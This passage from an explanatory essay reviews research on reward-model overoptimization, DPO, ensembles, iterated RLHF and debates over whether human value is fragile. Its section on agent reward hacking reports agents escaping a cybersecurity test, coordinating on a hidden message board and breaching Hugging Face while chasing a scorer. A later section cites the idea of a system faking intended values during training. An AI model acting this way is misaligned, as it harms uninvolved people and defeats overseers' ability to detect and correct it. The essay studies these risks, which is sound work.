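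| Distance d, relative to the peak | KL, relative to the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | −195% | 0% |
| 4 | 16 | −800% | −155% |

The lower rows are mostly extrapolation for best-of-n, because d only ranged from 0 to about 3.2. Under the formula, the gold score returns to zero by n = 60,000 only if it peaks by about n = 32. If it peaks at n = 100, it returns to zero at about 5 million responses per prompt.

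Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has a known fault near the start, where its slope is infinite, but a version without this fault extrapolated substantially worse.

Both formulas imply that the gold score eventually falls without limit, and Gao and colleagues describe the β term as leading to unbounded loss. But the best-of-n formula can't hold at every distance. As n grows, best-of-n settles on the response with the highest proxy score of all those the model can write. If responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so the gold score levels off at some finite value, which the formula doesn't give.

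A share of the peak gain also differs from retained value, because the fitted curves don't show what the same amount of optimization would achieve if it targeted the gold score directly.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as they grew. Under the formula, if α is 1 and β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak gold score rises from 1.36 to 1.79, and the distance at which it occurs rises from 2.7 to 4.5.

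More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't raise the gold score, but training once on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, even if one reached that error through size and the other through more data.

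In a comparison of language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger model exploited the proxy's errors about as much as the smaller one. Both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger model gained less from optimization because it started from a higher score. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may break down for models that can.

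Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning didn't change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so the penalty worked like stopping early. It did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the peak gold score and to go past it, because a model can change in many ways that don't affect its scores. The two gold score curves look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though the one for reinforcement learning peaks higher.

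### Training without a separate reward model

Developers can also train a language model directly on preference comparisons. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It has no separate reward model to exploit, but the trained model contains an implicit one. A response's implicit score is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start of training.

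Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same hump-shaped curve. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of KL constraint. Instead of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

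With loose constraints, models often did best after a quarter of a pass through the data, then got worse as they moved further from the starting model. The smallest model moved furthest and began to decline almost immediately. The largest showed little or no decline with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses instead of continually pushing them further apart.

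The reinforcement learning formula fits these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic curve in d fits about as well as the formula. These data aren't enough to determine which of the two is right, although they predict that the score returns to its starting value at different distances. Neither can hold indefinitely, because win rates can't fall below zero.

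The decline has a different explanation here, because nothing scores new responses during training. Suppose a dataset contains two contradictory comparisons, one that prefers A to B and one that prefers B to A, and a third response C never appears. DPO's training loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. It is as low as possible if the model gives A and B a probability of 50% each, but also if it gives C all the probability, even if C is terrible. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so many such solutions can exist.

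Rafailov and colleagues confirmed in a small artificial environment that all three methods shift probability to sequences absent from the training data. They also found that, among language models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit score wasn't clearly related to the quality of the summaries. Correcting for length, which DPO is known to exploit, didn't prevent the decline.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

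If different proxies make different mistakes, several together should be harder to exploit than one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* with five proxies trained on the same data from different random starting points. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The last two methods are pessimistic because they lower a response's score when the proxies disagree.

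Suppose four proxies score a response at 1 and the fifth wrongly scores it at 6, while all five score a second response at 1.5. The first response ranks higher by average score, 2 to 1.5. The second ranks higher by lowest score, 1.5 to 1, and by the average minus half the variance, 1.5 to 0.

The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. To imitate human disagreement, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels in some runs. With best-of-n, neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimization up to n = 12,500 (8.4 nats), but the plain average did when labels were noisy. Compared with a single proxy, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% without noise and by up to about 75% with noise.

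Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The pessimistic rules reduced the decline in gold score but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduces the rise and fall in gold score with a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. It also reports that one network with three scoring outputs performs about as well as three separate reward models, which reduces the computing power an ensemble needs.

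Results on human preference data were less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human comparisons of summaries and of assistant replies, and on a third task that rewarded summaries for consistency with their source. They made their ensembles more varied than usual by pretraining the underlying network five times from scratch, and compared these with ensembles whose members shared one pretrained network.

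Ensembles worked better when their reward models were pretrained separately. When the largest of these reward models were used to choose among summaries of Reddit posts, a separate evaluator rated the chosen summary above the starting model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with one that didn't. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's scores fell least often with ensembles whose models were pretrained separately.

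Errors that all five members shared still got through:

- The share of assistant replies in list format rose to roughly 50%, although it was about 8% among both preferred and rejected replies in the training data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became short and left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

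The choice of evaluator affected how much decline Eisenstein and colleagues found. Their main evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same data as the reward models it evaluated. When they instead used a language model that hadn't been trained on those data, they found more cases in which reinforcement learning made the outputs worse. An experiment can therefore understate overoptimization if its evaluator and proxy reward models were trained on the same comparisons. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the gold model as correct, but this means their experiment can't include errors that the gold model shares with the proxies.

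*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) bases pessimism on how unfamiliar a response is, rather than on disagreement between reward models. It trains a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on a language model's ordinary responses. When the network predicts poorly, the response is probably unfamiliar, so the method lowers its score. The test used mathematics problems, so the true reward was whether the answer was correct, and no gold model was needed. Predicting the reward model's own features worked substantially better than predicting those of a random network.

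*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces a reward model's single score with a probability distribution over possible scores and derives an adjusted score from it. Like ensembles, this approach can miss errors that a reward model shares with the people who labeled its training data.

### New preferences after each round

Another remedy is to stop before the decline, collect comparisons of the optimized model's new responses, train a new proxy on them and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula predicts if α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up. After k rounds that together cover a distance d, the gold score is

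R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With k rounds, the peak is k times as far away and k times as high. Four rounds would give four times the gain of one, since each round repeats the best part of the curve. Gao and colleagues expected this pattern to fail beyond some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a language model of 410 million parameters, with proxies of 70 million and 160 million and a gold model of 7 billion. In each round the gold model compared responses to 1,000 instructions. The prediction was too optimistic. Gold scores rose from round to round, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth.

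The worst results came from continuing each round from the previous round's model, which is the arrangement closest to the formula's assumptions. Once a model had overoptimized, later rounds often couldn't repair it, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original model each round and training the new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Restarting is safer, but it gives up the extra distance that the formula relies on. Combining proxies from different rounds helped little when the proxies were small and more when they were larger.

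This experiment also provides the clearest report of a large fall in the gold score. In the first round, the score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, a distance of about 14. If zero is the starting model's score, as it is for Gao and colleagues, the optimized model then scored worse than the model it started from. In the fourth round, models that restarted from the original stayed above zero even at high divergence.

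### How much optimization the data support

Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K).

They derive it from a simple model. Responses have independent, normally distributed gold values with standard deviation σ, and a random share p of them is relevant to each prompt. The policy receives the results of M comparisons and may move at most K from a starting policy that contains no information about the values. Two limits apply to its average gain.

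The KL budget K sets one limit on the gain. For any positive t, the gain can't exceed K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives a limit of σ√(2K) regardless of the amount of data.

The amount of data sets the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. All other responses have the average value as far as anyone can tell, so choosing them gains nothing. The policy can at best choose the best of the 2pM relevant responses, and the maximum of that many normal values exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

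Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that achieve a gain of the same order. When budgets are large, the upper limit is at most about √2 times the gain from their construction. The same result holds if labels are noisy, although the guaranteed gain is smaller.

The next table applies the upper limit to an example in which one response in 1,000 is relevant to each prompt. The second column gives the largest KL budget that can still raise the limit, and the third gives the equivalent number of best-of-n samples.

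| Comparisons | Largest useful KL budget | Equivalent n | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.9 nats | 18 | 2.0σ |
| 30,000 | 4.1 nats | About 165 | 2.9σ |
| 300,000 | 6.4 nats | About 1,630 | 3.6σ |
| 3,000,000 | 8.7 nats | About 16,300 | 4.2σ |

Ten times as much data supports about ten times as many samples, but each tenfold increase adds less to the gain.

The ratio of the two limits gives a rough measure of retained value, with the starting average as zero. At 8 nats, a policy that knew every gold value could gain at most 4.0σ, and the limit for 300,000 comparisons is 89% of that. The share falls to 25% at 100 nats and 8% at 1,000 nats. It approaches zero even though the gold score never has to fall, because the limit for perfect knowledge grows without bound in this model. If gold values had an upper bound, the share would stop shrinking. In the earlier model with normal errors,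 the proxy kept the same share at every pressure because it carried some information about every option, whereas the comparisons here give none about most responses.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site. Pairing the responses gave up to 300,000 comparisons, and the smallest proxy dataset had 600 comparisons. The proxies then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats at most.

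They also tried exponential tilting, which makes high-scoring responses more likely instead of always picking the top one. It approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, without training the language model.

For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any amount of optimization. A linear function of √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks with noiseless labels, and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. A linear function of M explained only 57% for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels. For that proxy, log M did almost as well as the proposed √(log M) with noiseless labels (99.0% compared with 99.2%) and slightly better with noisy ones. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, statistical tests favored √(log M).

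The fit is good even though the gold scores weren't quite normal. On four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, low scores were more extreme than high ones. However, using the peak for each proxy tests only how the gain depends on M, not whether gains switch from following K to following log M at the predicted point, or what happens after the peak.

In their theory, any budget beyond what the data support is wasted but not necessarily harmful. If the proxy scores every response at its expected gold value given the comparisons, any policy's expected gold score equals its expected proxy score. A larger budget can't lower the highest proxy score within reach, so the gold score levels off instead of falling. It falls only if the proxy overrates some responses relative to what the data imply, as trained networks evidently do. Even then, in this model, a policy that shifts toward responses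 nobody compared only returns to the starting average.

Aouad and colleagues plot full curves for the smallest proxy at four dataset sizes, but they don't report how far gold scores fell after the peak or whether any ended below their starting values. As a rough guide, the older best-of-n formula implies that the gold score at 8,192 responses is below its starting value only if it peaked before about n = 19.

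## What the experiments can say about the value of outcomes

Overoptimization curves plot the "gold" score that a learned model gives to chat replies against optimization pressure, measured as KL divergence. Using these curves to estimate how much value survives an error in an AI's objective requires assuming that the gold score measures value, that it has a meaningful zero, that KL divergence corresponds to power over the world, and that the fitted formulas hold far outside the tested range.

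### What the curves establish

The decline under heavy optimization is real and fairly regular. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted best-of-n results well beyond the data they used to choose their formula. They also saw similar-looking curves in a second setting, where a language model answered questions by browsing the web. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with newer models and a gold model more than ten times as large, and the best achievable gain again depended smoothly on the amount of preference data.

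The decline also rules out the most reassuring account of the errors, in which they are independent of the gold scores and both are normally distributed, so the gold score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to replies unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may learn that longer replies are better, which stops being true once the replies get long enough.

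The experiments are good evidence that ordinary training leaves errors an optimizer can find, and that more data and larger proxies reduce the damage. This holds even if the gold model's judgments are wrong, because the gold model only has to be a complicated function that another network learns from comparisons. Moderate optimization also raised the gold score once a proxy had enough data, which is evidence that some errors don't ruin the result from the start.

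### The gold score as a measure of value

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the gap between labels and human intent. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on the judgments of people fooled by this behavior would score it highly. A proxy that copied the mistake would count as accurate, and the gold curve would show no loss.

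A check by Raychev and colleagues shows how much results can depend on the judge. Their gold judge rated writers trained by immediate judges above writers trained by judges that reasoned first. In two of the matched pairs, the writers' best ratings differed by 135 and 269 Elo points, which implies that the higher-rated writer should win about 69% and 82% of story comparisons. A different judge preferred the higher-rated writer's stories in 17 of 40 comparisons (43%) for the first pair and 25 of 40 (63%) for the second.

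These samples are small. The gold judge also picked which versions of the writers to compare, which favors high ratings from that judge. Both judges come from the same model family, so even agreement between them would have been weak evidence of quality. Raychev and colleagues suggest that on unfamiliar stories, trained judges may revert to the preferences of the models they started from. They propose comparing the gold judge with its original model on the same pairs of stories, but haven't done so.

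A gold model understates the decline when it shares blind spots with the proxy, but it can also exaggerate the decline by scoring good but unfamiliar replies too low. A reader can't correct for these errors without knowing which is more common.

### The missing zero

Gold scores have no natural zero. Gao and colleagues measure them in standard deviations from the starting model's average, so a fall from 1 to 0.5 means that half the gain over the starting model is lost. But if a worthless reply would score −9, the same fall is from 10 units above worthless to 9.5, a loss of 5%.

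The scoring scale has no point that marks an outcome as worthless. Wrong replies to the sponge riddle scored from −0.52 to 0.55, although all would be equally useless to someone who only wanted the answer.

Elo ratings have the same problem, because they depend on which opponents a model faces. In the experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the pairing of a 4-billion-parameter immediate judge with a writer of the same size has a peak rating of 961 in one set of comparisons and 1,488 in another. Only differences within a set are meaningful, and even those don't show how much better one story is than another. Writers trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training. By the usual formula, the peak version would beat the final one 68% of the time, but that rate doesn't show whether the final stories were slightly worse or unreadable.

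A better reference point would be the baseline proposed by Marklund and colleagues, which is the value of the world without the agent. For a chat assistant, that means the value of what its users would have achieved without it. A model that scores replies can't score this baseline, because a user working alone produces no reply.

### KL divergence and power over the world

KL divergence measures how much a system's behavior has changed, which can differ greatly from how much the change matters. Suppose a model faces 577 choices between two equally likely synonyms and learns to always pick the first. Its KL divergence from its original behavior is 400 nats, but hardly any reader would notice the change. By contrast, making a one-in-1,000 disaster certain, as in the earlier example, took only 10 bits, or 6.9 nats. Gao and colleagues likewise warn that a very small, well-aimed change could substantially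 alter behavior.

A limit on KL divergence does restrict outcomes, because the distribution of outcomes can't move further than the distribution of behavior as long as the environment responds to the same actions in the same way. This is useful when the limit is a few nats, but a limit of 400 nats excludes almost nothing, since an outcome that began with a probability of one in 10¹⁷⁴ could become certain.

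Power also depends on how well a system understands its environment, which KL divergence doesn't measure. Marklund and colleagues, who argue that catastrophe requires competence, note that most reward hacking reported so far has been benign. They also distinguish objectives that judge outcomes from objectives that judge actions directly. In the reward-model experiments, the reply is both the action and the whole outcome, because nothing that happens after someone reads it affects the score. So the experiments can't test what a system would do to the world to get a higher score.

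### Three curves with the same peak

Even if gold scores measured value perfectly, the shape of the curve beyond the tested range would still matter. Let d again be the square root of the KL divergence, and consider three curves that all reach a peak score of 1 at d = 5. The first follows the best-of-n formula, d(0.4 − 0.04d). The second follows the reinforcement learning formula, d(0.522 − 0.2 log d). The third matches the second up to the peak and then stays flat, as the theory of Aouad and colleagues predicts for a proxy that makes the best use of its data.

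The last two columns of the table show the scores at d = 20 converted into retained value, assuming that optimizing the gold score directly would yield a score of 2. They set zero value at scores of −10 and −2, respectively.

| Curve | d = 3 | d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 20 | Retained at d = 20, zero at −10 | Retained at d = 20, zero at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.84 | 1 | 0 | −8 | 17% | −150% |
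| Reinforcement learning | 0.91 | 1 | 0.61 | −1.5 | 70% | 11% |
| Plateau | 0.91 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 92% | 75% |

At d = 6, just past the peak, the three scores are still within 0.04 of each other, and experimental noise could easily hide a difference that small. By d = 20, retained value ranges from −150% to 92%, depending on the curve and where zero is set.

The two declining curves belong to one family, d(α − βd^γ), which Gao and colleagues also tried. It is the best-of-n formula when γ = 1 and approaches the reinforcement learning formula as γ approaches 0. With γ = 0.5 and the same peak, the score at d = 20 is −4. The best fits to their reinforcement learning data had small values of γ, which favors the milder decline, but the score never levels off under any of these formulas.

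Best-of-n sampling could never reach the largest distances in the table. It would need about 200 billion responses to each prompt to reach a distance of 5, and about 10¹⁷⁴ to reach 20. Gao and colleagues tried 60,000. Reinforcement learning can go much further. Wolf and colleagues used it to pass a distance of 14, where one small model's gold score had fallen below zero. This is evidence against a plateau for that model, but it doesn't show where the score would stop falling.

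### Errors about replies and errors about futures

Most errors that experimenters find in reward models concern style, such as a preference for length, lists and confident formatting. These preferences resemble a wrong weight on something people care about a little. In Yudkowsky's examples, the objective omits something people value, which can do far more damage when the missing good is indispensable.

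One result comes closer to Yudkowsky's examples. One of the writers that Raychev and colleagues trained began 94% of its stories with the same line when its gold rating peaked. The gold judge compares two stories written for the same prompt, so it cannot penalize repetition across prompts. This is a small version of what Yudkowsky describes when boredom is left out of an AI's values, and it occurred without anyone designing it. The loss of value depends on how many of the stories a person reads, which the gold rating does not take into account. Someone who reads one story loses little, but someone who reads a hundred might find the collection nearly worthless.

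It is unclear whether errors about whole futures would be larger or smaller than those in the experiments. They could be larger because people have never compared outcomes that only a far more capable system could bring about, so the proxy would have to extrapolate much further. But the comparison that matters most is also easier, which could make the errors smaller. People often disagree about which of two decent stories is better, but few would hesitate to choose a thriving civilization over an empty planet. A proxy that is unreliable on close calls could still get that comparison right, though a strong optimizer would search for cases where the proxy gets it wrong.

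### Reward hacking by agents

Agents that use tools provide a different kind of evidence because their actions have effects beyond a reply. Most of their reward hacks in 2025 and 2026 were simple shortcuts, such as finding answers on public websites, but some were more elaborate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. The agent broke into the original through a flaw in the testing interface and submitted a copy.

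The most serious case that OpenAI describes there happened in July 2026, when its agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concludes that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

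The breach shows that an agent pursuing a score can harm people who have nothing to do with its task. The score left out their interests, much as the proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out some attributes. But the breach doesn't fit on an overoptimization curve, because the harm grew while the agents' scores, according to OpenAI, did not improve. Many of the agents already had the answers they needed and kept going because they expected a further check, which the scorer didn't perform.

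The breach doesn't provide a figure for retained value either. OpenAI describes the damage as affected servers, stolen credentials and a limited amount of exposed private data, and nobody has estimated what share of any larger value was lost. People were worse off than if the agents had never run, at least in the direct effects, so the outcome was below the baseline. It was also far from orthogonal value, where the benefits of past human activity would be gone. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to rerun the models involved, count similar incidents during training and test the effect of removing parts of the training data. This work would help explain how often such behavior occurs and why, but it wouldn't measure how much value the behavior destroys.

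### Monitoring and retraining

An overoptimization curve describes a system that keeps optimizing one fixed proxy. Retraining the proxy along the way could greatly change the result. In the reinforcement learning example, a single run to d = 20 ends at −1.5. If developers instead trained a new proxy after every 5 units of distance, the formula that Gao and colleagues derive for repeated rounds predicts a score of 4. When Wolf and colleagues tried four rounds, the actual gains were smaller. Gao and colleagues also note that, under their assumptions, retraining doesn't remove the part of the error that slows the gain from the start.

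Both remedies depend on people noticing what has gone wrong. In late May, before the Hugging Face breach, one team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was, and the alert that led to the discovery of the breach came on July 19. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that its safeguards for released products would have detected the activity. Training can also make things worse when its signal is flawed. In a run that contributed to the main model involved, training rewarded agents for probing their test environment, and they did so more and more often as the run went on.

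The curves therefore overstate the danger from a system that people can watch, stop and retrain. They may understate the danger from a system that can hide what it is doing or prevent people from correcting it. The models in the reward-model experiments could not do either of these things.

### An experiment that would measure retained value

A relevant experiment would need a world in which researchers can calculate the true value of any outcome without a learned judge. The gridworld of Marklund and colleagues, with orthogonal value at zero, is a simple example. Suppose the bad cell is far away and an agent moves to where its proxy places the good cell. If the proxy is off by 2 steps, the agent earns 92% of the maximum reward on every later step. An error of 5 steps leaves 61%, 10 steps leaves 14%, and 15 steps leaves 1%. This is a true curve of retained value against the size of the error,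 but its shape comes directly from the reward formula. Marklund and colleagues concede that a person might not regard any path through the grid as a catastrophe.

Minecraft would be a better test because players can build things there that people would be sorry to lose. Researchers could write a program that scores a city on many features, some of which matter only in combination, and hide the program from the agents. They would use its scores to label comparisons between cities, then train proxies on those labels in the ordinary way instead of choosing the proxies' errors themselves. People would build for a while before an agent joined them.

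Three further runs would fix the scale:

- People continue building without an agent, which gives the baseline.
- The blocks are arranged at random, which gives an estimate of orthogonal value.
- An equally capable agent optimizes the hidden program directly, which gives full value.

The researchers would then vary the amount of preference data and the agent's ability. They could measure ability by how well the agent achieves arbitrary goals, which is closer to power over the world than KL divergence is. They would have to keep increasing ability past the point where true value peaked, until true value leveled off or fell to orthogonal value. Repeating the runs with people who can inspect the city, retrain the proxy or stop the agent would show how much oversight helps, especially if some agents could interfere with it.

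Any program that researchers can write is simpler than what people want from the future, so a result for one city would prove little. A trend across increasingly complicated programs would be more informative. Value fragility would gain support if retained value at high ability kept falling toward zero as the programs became more complicated, even with much more preference data, and would lose support if retained value settled well above the baseline.

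## How likely the destructive errors are

A proof that some ruinous proxy can pass a test doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. The danger depends on both how much value each possible error would destroy and how probable that error is. The theorems are about the loss, while much of the dispute over whether value is fragile is about the probability.

### One wrong score in a thousand

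Cross and colleagues concede that their catastrophic proxies are unnatural. They note that calculating how likely such proxies are would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce, which their model doesn't include.

The choice of distribution can matter more than the size of the error. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with true values from 0 to 0.999, suppose the proxy scores exactly one output wrongly and the system always picks the output with the highest score.

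- If the error gives the top score to the worst output, no value survives.
- If it gives the top score to an output chosen at random, 50% survives on average.
- If it gives a random output a random score between 0 and 1, that output wins only about once in 1,000 times, and 99.95% survives on average.

The theorem about wrongly scored states concerns the worst of these cases. If the wrong scores are random, even frequent errors do little damage. When 100 of the 1,000 outputs have random scores, one of them gets the highest score about 10% of the time, and about 95% of the value survives on average. Real errors are unlikely to be random, since reward models have systematic biases, such as scoring long answers too highly.

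Omissions do harm more reliably. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, any attribute that the proxy ignores falls to its minimum, so the risk depends on how likely training is to leave out something important.

### Simplicity and the choice of machine

One way to assign probabilities is to assume that training favors simple functions, and Cross and colleagues cite evidence that it does. A simplicity prior gives a function whose shortest program is L bits long a probability proportional to 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the probability. Suppose the shortest program for the true objective has 1,000 bits, and a ruinous proxy adds a spike that takes 50 more bits to describe. The proxy is then about a quadrillion times less likely than the true objective.

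But the length of a program depends on the universal Turing machine that runs it. Someone could design a machine that outputs the ruinous proxy whenever a program begins with 1. If the program begins with 0, the machine skips that digit and runs the rest as usual. On this machine the ruinous proxy takes 1 bit and the true objective takes 1,001, so the ruinous proxy is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely.

In many uses of simplicity priors, the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate, because switching machines changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. More data may not help here, because the two objectives fit the data equally well as long as no training example lands on the spike. Their relative probability then stays at the value set by the choice of machine.

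Nobody would choose such a contrived machine, but a result would require an assumption about which machine best represents a real training process. An experiment could partly replace that assumption. Researchers could train 100 networks on the same comparisons from different random starting points, optimize hard against each one in a small world where they can calculate true value, and count the ruinous outcomes. If none of the 100 were ruinous, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 3%, though only for that kind of network, data and world.

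### Learned values and forgotten noses

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that training is unlikely to produce the errors in Yudkowsky's examples. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but networks that learn from many examples make different mistakes. She found almost no anatomically strange faces on a website that generates portraits of nonexistent people, though she once saw one of neon green goo. She suspects that the examples of forgotten values suited how people planned to build AI in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion after the methods changed.

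She uses d for the distance between an AI's values and the human values it was meant to learn, and asks whether d is small enough rather than whether it is zero. More training data makes d smaller. People also learn many of their values from examples, so AI systems' values might differ from people's about as much as people's values differ from each other's.

Grace describes human values as a region rather than a point, because people would probably still disagree after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell inside that region, the future it shaped should be no worse, on average, than one shaped by some other person. She grants that such a future could still be a great loss to someone who would find their own ideal future much better than anyone else's.

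She also says she can't describe values that would be disastrous yet are close enough to human values for training to produce them. A slightly different concept of justice, or a little too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy, doesn't seem disastrous.

The evidence from faces is limited, because looking at samples reveals only common errors. Grace shows eight faces that she did not select for quality. Even if all eight are flawless, the site could produce deformed faces up to 31% of the time, at 95% confidence. A much larger sample would lower that figure but still be weak evidence about the rare outputs that a strong optimizer might seek out.

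Grace makes one large exception to her argument. A system might understand that it is in training and pretend to have the intended values so that people will deploy it. Training would then put no pressure on its real values to stay close to the intended ones, and d could be very large.

### Typical faces and maximal faces

In forum discussions of the face analogy, critics replied that an image generator draws typical faces, whereas a powerful optimizer would search for whatever scores highest. They wanted to see the image that a network scores as most facelike. When researchers adjust an image directly to maximize a network's response, they tend to get noise and meaningless fine patterns. Defenders answered that a generator also has a most probable face, which it produces when its random inputs are set to zero, and that this face looks normal.

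Both observations can be correct. A generator's most probable face lies near the middle of the photographs it learned from, while the image a classifier scores highest may not resemble any photograph. An AI system that imitates good human decisions is more like the generator. The critics' objection applies more strongly to a system that searches for the plan a learned evaluator scores highest, because that is more like searching for the classifier's highest-scoring image.

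Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses the same test with cats. Current image models produce reasonable pictures when asked for the most catlike image possible. But a system may not know what it would respond to most strongly, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them, so Carlsmith leans toward searching directly for the input that a network most confidently classifies as a cat. Because it is unclear what a similar search would find in a human brain, a bizarre result for a network wouldn't prove that its concept of a cat is worse than a person's.

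Critics also questioned what it means for learned values to be "close" to human ones. Two objectives that seem almost identical to people may be far apart in a network's internal representation, and vice versa. Optimists expect networks trained on richer data to learn human notions of similarity, as they seem to do for objects such as trees. Pessimists doubt that this extends to values, because people disagree about values more than they do about what a tree is, and because values also concern situations that will never occur and so never appear in data.

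Part of this disagreement is about the standard of proof. The optimists predict that learned values will probably be close enough. The pessimists think a prediction that nobody can verify is almost useless for safety. They argue that an engineer designing the world's longest bridge would want simulations of the new design as well as a good record for shorter bridges.

### Which errors, and under what conditions

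People who argue about whether value is fragile often have different situations in mind. Fragility depends on what changes and on how the rest of the world responds. The change might corrupt the data of a system that is still learning, or it might alter the finished objective of a maximizer. Even with the same altered objective, a maximizer and a quantilizer can produce very different futures.

The damage from an error also depends on the society around the AI. Two people who agree on how wrong the objectives are may still disagree about whether value is fragile. Someone who expects a single system to take over suddenly may say it is, while someone who expects many systems that people can correct may deny it. If AI systems gain influence gradually, the result depends partly on whether people correct the systems' errors faster than the systems gain control.

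A formula separates these disagreements. Let P(e) be the probability that a training method produces error e, and let R(e, c) be the retained value when a system with that error operates under conditions c, which include its power, its design and the oversight it faces. The average retained value under those conditions is

Σ P(e) × R(e, c),

where the sum covers every possible error. The theorems about ruinous proxies describe R when optimization is unlimited. Grace's argument from faces is mainly about P, and disagreements about sudden takeover are about c.

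### Differences between people

If even the slightest difference in values is ruinous under extreme optimization, differences between people should be ruinous too. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith observes that the extremal Goodhart argument, as usually stated, sets no minimum size for the difference. Two people might both want to fill the universe with bliss but define perfect bliss slightly differently. By this reasoning, each would find the other's universe almost worthless. People's values also change over time, so they would have similar reason to distrust their later selves.

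Some of Carlsmith's friends hold values that Yudkowsky considers ruinous. They wouldn't mind repeating the best experience forever, or having wonderful experiences that correspond to nothing real. Carlsmith also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a route through the city and then separate. The theories agree about stealing from the poor and giving to charity, but recommend very different things when taken to extremes.

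One could accept that a future optimized for one person's values would be nearly worthless to other people, or claim that people's values would converge after enough reflection. Carlsmith regards strong convergence as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He also thinks that many people would do much better with the universe than an AI that filled it with paperclips. If he is right about that, and convergence isn't the reason, value can survive some differences in values even under extreme optimization. The argument for fragility would then have to show that an AI's errors are larger than those differences.

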